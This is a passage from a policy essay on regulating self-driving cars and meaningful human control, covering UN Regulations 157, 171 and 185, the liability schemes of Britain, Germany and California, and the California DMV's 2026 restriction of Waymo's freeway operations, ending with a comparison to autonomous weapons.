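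Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, argued that a hypothetical careful driver is not an adequate benchmark without objective criteria for measuring whether a system is equivalent to one. It also warned that a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" if only the manufacturer judged it. This warning applies most to the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator mostly acts after the cars are on the road. Under Regulation 185, an approval authority has to assess the safety case before sale. The criticism about objective criteria applies everywhere, because two competent authorities could disagree about whether the same evidence is sufficient.

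Consumer Reports also asked that manufacturers report how many miles their systems had driven, along with their crashes. Without the mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate, and a company with 10 crashes in a million miles would look worse than one with five crashes in a thousand miles.

In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on indicators that could reveal danger before anyone is hurt (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The researchers tested them on driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. An indicator based on the distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. If a regulator set a limit on such an indicator, the comparison with a careful driver would be easier to check. However, an indicator that recognises crashes in human driving may work less well for automated vehicles.

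### Unfinished business at the handover

Regulation 185 is less specific than Regulation 157 where the earlier rule is most precise. *The UN GTR for ADS*, published by the software company AUTOCRYPT, says the new rules distinguish features that need a "fallback user" from those that don't. If a feature needs one, the car must verify that the user is ready before it hands over control, and must bring itself to a safe state if the user doesn't respond.

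By October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC were already asking for corrections. The summaries of their papers from GlobalAutoRegs show how much a handover rule has to specify:

- The text does not clearly define when a handover that the system initiates begins. The five want an advance notice to the user not to count as the start.
- The user must be "suitably engaged". They would require her to be physically able to reach the controls, to look at the parts of the scene that matter, and to have responded properly to the handover.
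- The car should keep safe control until the handover is complete, reduce its own steering and braking gradually as she takes over, and increase them again if the car becomes unsafe.
- Films and other distractions that the car provides should stop when the handover begins, as Regulation 157 already requires for the car's own screens.

These proposals would bring the rule closer to what the take-over experiments suggest, because a hand on the wheel would no longer be enough to take over. The third is especially valuable because the driver and the system would share control during the handover, so a driver who grabs the wheel in a panic would not suddenly have to handle the problem alone.

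Britain found a different defect in Regulation 185. Some requirements have no matching provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions match no requirement. However it is worded, a requirement fails the fourth enforceability question if nobody is told how to check it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, working groups plan at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

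### How much of tracking and tracing the rules capture

Regulations 157 and 171 and the two ISO standards describe drivers as available, engaged or responsible, and systems as controllable or free of unreasonable risk. None of them uses the term "meaningful human control", but they answer most of the five enforceability questions.

| Question | Regulation 157 | Regulation 171 | Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|---|
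| Who must act? | Manufacturer, with a driver who can take over | Manufacturer, with a driver who supervises | Manufacturer, with a fallback user for some features |
| What is required? | Drive, check the driver, and hand over or stop | Assist the driver and keep her engaged | Drive as safely as a careful human |
| At what threshold? | 10 seconds, two signs of availability, the cut-in formula | About five seconds of hands off the wheel or eyes off the road before a warning, and some physical limits | Mostly "competent and careful" and "no unreasonable risk" |
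| Shown by what evidence? | Tests, an audit and a data recorder | Tests, an audit and monitoring after sale | A safety case, audits, tests, a data recorder and monitoring after sale |
| With what consequence? | Refusal or loss of approval | Refusal or loss of approval | The same, once it is in force |

The rules cover the part of tracking that almost everyone agrees on. Cars must respond to obstacles, obey traffic law and, under Regulation 157, anticipate what others may do. The rules largely avoid conflicts between reasons, because Regulation 157 limits cars to roads without cyclists and Regulation 171 leaves the decision to the driver. A driverless taxi in a city has to share the road with cyclists and has no driver to decide. Under Regulation 185, whether it should wait behind the bicycle will depend on what a careful human driver would do, and careful drivers disagree about that.

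Newer software makes even the agreed part harder to verify. In "end-to-end" systems, a single AI model does everything from recognising objects to deciding where to steer. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan noted that such systems give limited insight into their decisions and make it difficult to reproduce a failure or find its cause. An inspector can still change one fact at a time and observe how the car responds, but a safety case that explains why it responds that way will be harder to write. The Netherlands has proposed regulating the AI through the manufacturer's processes, partly to avoid a new approval for every update to the model. However, an update can change the behaviour that the authority tested.

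The data recorders are the most useful contribution to tracing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summary describes a proposal to require the recorder in the global regulation to keep images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. In Tempe, that would have covered the 5.6 seconds between the first detection of Elaine Herzberg and the impact. Investigators could use the images to compare what was visible with what the car did, which they cannot do with the log under Regulation 157.

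The regulations do much less to ensure that a suitable person is in place before a crash. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to provide educational material and bars them from using marketing terms that national authorities consider misleading. But it states that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers will read and understand the material. On the weaker reading of the tracing condition, a driver who could have read the material is in a position to understand the car. Dutch driving examiners found that nobody takes responsibility for teaching drivers, and this reading probably does not address that problem.

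A company's safety management system is the natural place to name a person who understands a hazard and has the authority to stop a release. But all three regulations place the duty on the manufacturer as an organisation, so a company can comply even if the people who understand a hazard and those who can stop a release work in different departments. They may soon work in different companies. Britain and its approval authority have explored whether a supplier could obtain approval for a driving system separately from the vehicle, so that several manufacturers could install it. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of their paper, the possible difficulties include suppliers withholding information and unclear legal responsibility.

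## Who answers for a self-driving car in law

Type approval decides whether a manufacturer may sell a car, but the police still need somebody to deal with if it later runs a red light with nobody driving. Traffic law has traditionally held the driver responsible for nearly everything, from speeding to causing a death. Britain, Germany and California have each chosen somebody to take the driver's place, but none requires that party to control the car from moment to moment.

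### Britain's authorised company

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The Xiaomi SU7 would not qualify, because its driver had to watch the road. A taxi whose remote operator watches a video feed, ready to brake, would not qualify either. The Act's main scheme therefore concerns driving that no human controls in the everyday sense.

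Before authorising a vehicle, the government must conclude that it can travel autonomously, safely and legally in specified places and circumstances. The Act defines "safely" as to an acceptably safe standard and "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of a traffic infraction, but gives no figure for either. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles, which should ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they make Britain's roads safer overall. This is a higher standard than the average driver meets, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

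Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer. This company has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the test. It must be of good repute, financially sound and competent, and a public register records its name. The government can suspend an authorisation as soon as it suspects a breach and opens an enquiry, and a single traffic infraction is sufficient grounds for doing so.

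Some authorised features need a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who could take control but is not doing so. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives while the feature is engaged. She can still commit other offences, such as using the car without insurance. She loses the immunity if the car issues a transition demand and she does not take over before the transition period ends. The Act requires this period to be long enough for her to prepare and take control, and the demand to be perceptible to users with disabilities. Unlike UN Regulation 157, it does not set the period in seconds.

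Other features don't need anyone on board who can drive. One example, from the law firm SHMA's guide *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, is a self-driving airport shuttle bus. For these journeys, the government can require a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The Act leaves the rules for the operator's remote staff to later regulations.

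A separate 2018 law covers compensation. When an automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Much of this scheme has not yet been implemented. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved the safety principles. In June 2025 ministers said they would allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026, using a separate permit scheme in the Act. They said they would implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. A call for evidence on the detailed regulations ran until March 2026. On the ministers' timetable, the authorised company's duties will not be tested in practice before July 2027.

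### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. Unlike the British Act, the German law itself requires a technical supervisor, a natural person who can switch off the automated driving from outside the vehicle and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly and may look after several at once.

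Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid line. The vehicle must put itself in a safe state, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor then decides whether the vehicle may depart from the normal traffic rules to pass the van. If she orders a manoeuvre of her own that would endanger somebody, the vehicle must stay in a safe state instead of carrying it out.

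The law also ranks some of the reasons that tracking requires a vehicle to respond to. When harm is unavoidable, the vehicle must give human life the highest priority, and it may not weigh one person's life against another's by personal characteristics such as age.

The law divides responsibility among the manufacturer, the keeper and the supervisor. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle meets the technical requirements and must train the people who operate it. The keeper, who runs the vehicle at its own expense, must maintain it and ensure that somebody carries out the supervisor's tasks. The keeper is also liable to crash victims regardless of fault. The supervisor answers for her own duties, such as switching off the system when the vehicle signals her to. A 2022 regulation required supervisors to have a technical qualification, a driving licence and training from the manufacturer.

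### California's permit holder

California puts most duties on the manufacturer, a term that includes a company that adds driving software to a car built by someone else. Under *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state Department of Motor Vehicles' rules for commercial service, the manufacturer must hold a permit, submit a safety case and accept financial responsibility for crashes.

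California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes two kinds of remote staff. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, while a remote assistant only gives the car information, advice or a revised goal. Remote drivers need a state permit and a good driving record. Assistants need a driving licence, and the company must train and certify them for each type of request they handle. Both must be able to immobilise the car. The company must also explain how it decides how many assistants to have on duty, but the rules set no minimum per car.

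Remote staffing matters in an emergency. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Since July 2026, companies' remote staff have had to answer such calls within 30 seconds. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has confirmed to the Assembly that a foreign driving licence is valid for remote work, so the person who answers may be in another country.

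Police officers faced a different problem, because a traffic ticket has to be issued to a driver. Since July 2026 they have been able to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers. The manufacturer must forward it to the California DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the behaviour as dangerous. A manufacturer that fails to do so may lose its permit, according to the DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

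The notice carries no specified penalty. A human driver who runs a red light pays a fine and can eventually lose her licence, but the Assembly's staff found it unclear what the department would do with a notice. They also pointed out that the police need not send the department a copy, which is true only after a traffic stop. If the officer never stops the car, the regulation requires that both the manufacturer and the department get a copy. Even without a fine, a series of notices could be useful as evidence that a fault keeps recurring.

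| | Britain | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for how the car drives? | The authorised company | The keeper and the manufacturer, each for their own duties | The manufacturer that holds the permit |
| What must remote staff do? | Help a licensed operator detect and respond to problems, under rules still to come | Approve proposed manoeuvres and switch the system off when necessary | Assist or drive, and be able to immobilise the car |
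| Must anybody watch constantly? | No | No | No |

### Waymo on the freeway

On 18 May 2026, Waymo robotaxis drove into active construction zones on California freeways. A passenger's video shows a car speeding through the cones and past police (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*). Waymo issued a recall, suspended freeway service for about two months and returned with software that it said handled construction zones better.

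According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame in November. In a separate incident on Interstate 280, two highway patrol cars were swerving between lanes to hold back traffic. A Waymo tried to pass them, and when an officer swerved, it tried to drive around him, but nobody was hurt.

The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both Waymo's commercial permit and its driverless-testing permit. The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard", the legal test for restricting a permit immediately. The regulations define this as a condition substantially likely to cause severe injury unless operations stop or are reduced before an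 investigation can finish. The department therefore did not have to wait for a crash or prove that anyone at Waymo had been careless.

Before April 2026 the department could suspend or revoke a permit but not restrict it, according to the Assembly's staff. In 2023, when cars from a rival company, Cruise, were blocking emergency crews, officials did not want to shut the service down, so they negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in its fleet. That October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the company lost its driverless permits amid claims that it had misrepresented the crash. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the restrictions officials can now impose, including limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather.

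The Waymo restriction was correspondingly narrow. Waymo's cars continued to carry passengers on city streets, and the company said freeway testing with trained specialists would continue, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Waymo also paused freeway rides in other states. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 service areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

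To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must show the department that it has taken effective corrective action. The regulations let a company submit data on its fix, and the department must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. A company also has five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile. The regulations don't specify how many closures a car must handle correctly before it may return. This is a weakness, because the corrections Waymo made after May did not prevent the incidents in November.

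Few crashes involving autonomous vehicles have caused serious injuries. According to the Assembly's staff, companies reported 218 injury crashes and two deaths to the federal regulator between 2021 and June 2026, and only seven of the injury crashes were serious. These totals cover every company, not just Waymo, and without the mileage they are not enough to establish whether the cars are safer than human drivers. They also don't undermine the department's decision, because the November incidents injured nobody and so would not appear in a count of injury crashes.

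An overall crash rate can also hide a problem in one setting. If a fleet drove 1% of its miles on freeways and crashed there ten times as often per mile as in the city, its overall crash rate would be only 9% higher than its city rate. Under Britain's Act, vehicles are assessed separately for different places and circumstances to avoid this problem, so a car could pass for city streets but fail for motorways.

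The case also shows the limits of remote staff. A remote assistant typically helps when a car detects that it cannot manage, so a car that mistakes a police blockade for slow traffic may not alert one. California lets emergency officials order a company to clear its cars from an area, but the company has two minutes to pass on the instruction, in which time a car travelling at 105 km/h covers 3.5 km. The power is well suited to a fire that will burn for hours but much less useful when two officers have just started to slow the traffic.

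### A company in place of a person

In all three places, somebody answers for a driverless car even if nobody controlled what it did. Whether this satisfies the tracing condition is open to dispute.

On the favourable view, it does, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the responsible person only to understand the system and their own responsibility for it, not to steer or watch. A company that could lose its permit has a strong reason to employ such people and listen to them. British investigators can also identify them. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can order a company to produce a particular individual to answer questions, including somebody who has left the company or never worked in Britain. That would help close the accountability gaps that remain even if the critics are right that there is no gap in blame.

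The objection is that, as with type approval, a company can meet its legal duties while different people hold the knowledge and the authority. Britain's Act comes close to dealing with this by allowing regulations that require a company to nominate a consenting individual, but that person would be responsible only for the information the company gives the government. The company does not have to nominate anyone to be responsible for how the car drives.

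Germany does require a human technical supervisor, but she may be the wrong person to answer for the car. She understands her role and has real authority over the manoeuvres she approves, but she did not design the software and may never learn of a fault that does not trigger a request. If courts treated her as the driver, she could become a moral crumple zone, like the safety operator in Tempe. Holding the keeper liable regardless of fault reduces that danger, at least for compensation.

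There is also a good case that these laws were never meant to track moral responsibility. An insurer pays for a crash that it did nothing to cause. Most people would blame a user-in-charge who sees her car heading for a pedestrian and could easily brake but chooses to keep watching a film, yet she would seem to be immune from prosecution for the way the car drove.

This separation is often sensible. Victims get paid without having to work out which engineer made a mistake, and passengers don't face prosecution for software they could not have checked. But naming a liable company is a substitute for tracing, and does not prove that anyone meets the condition. It works well for compensating victims and getting faults corrected, but less well for ensuring, before anyone is hurt, that a person who understands a hazard can keep the car off the road. Britain has yet to finish its detailed regulations,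 so it could easily strengthen the substitute by requiring companies to nominate someone for the safety of the driving as well as for the paperwork.

### Why the model does not suit weapons

A similar law for autonomous weapons would make the state or the manufacturer answerable and let the weapon operate on its own. Crootof's proposal for war torts adopts the compensation part of this approach, but the other parts depend on conditions that seldom exist in war.

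California could restrict Waymo because the department and the company are separate, and the company needs a permit. An army usually answers for its weapons only to the government that bought them, and no outside authority can suspend their use after a series of incidents. The department also learned of the problem from incidents that hurt nobody and happened on public roads, in front of police and passengers. The enemy may be the only witness to a weapon's near misses, and the army may classify its own records.

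Money is also a poorer remedy for drone strikes than for car crashes. A crash victim in London can claim from an insurer under the law of the country where she lives, but a family whose house is hit by a foreign drone may have no court that will hear the claim, a problem that already exists in the law on state responsibility.

The greatest difference between driverless cars and weapons is what the law requires before any harm occurs. Road law can judge a driverless car by its results, because the car's task is to avoid hurting anyone and a careful human driver provides a benchmark. A weapon's task is to destroy something, and the commander must first judge whether the target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Compensating victims afterwards does not make up for skipping that judgement. A robotaxi can also usually pull over and wait for help when it meets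 something its designers never imagined, but a missile in its final dive cannot.
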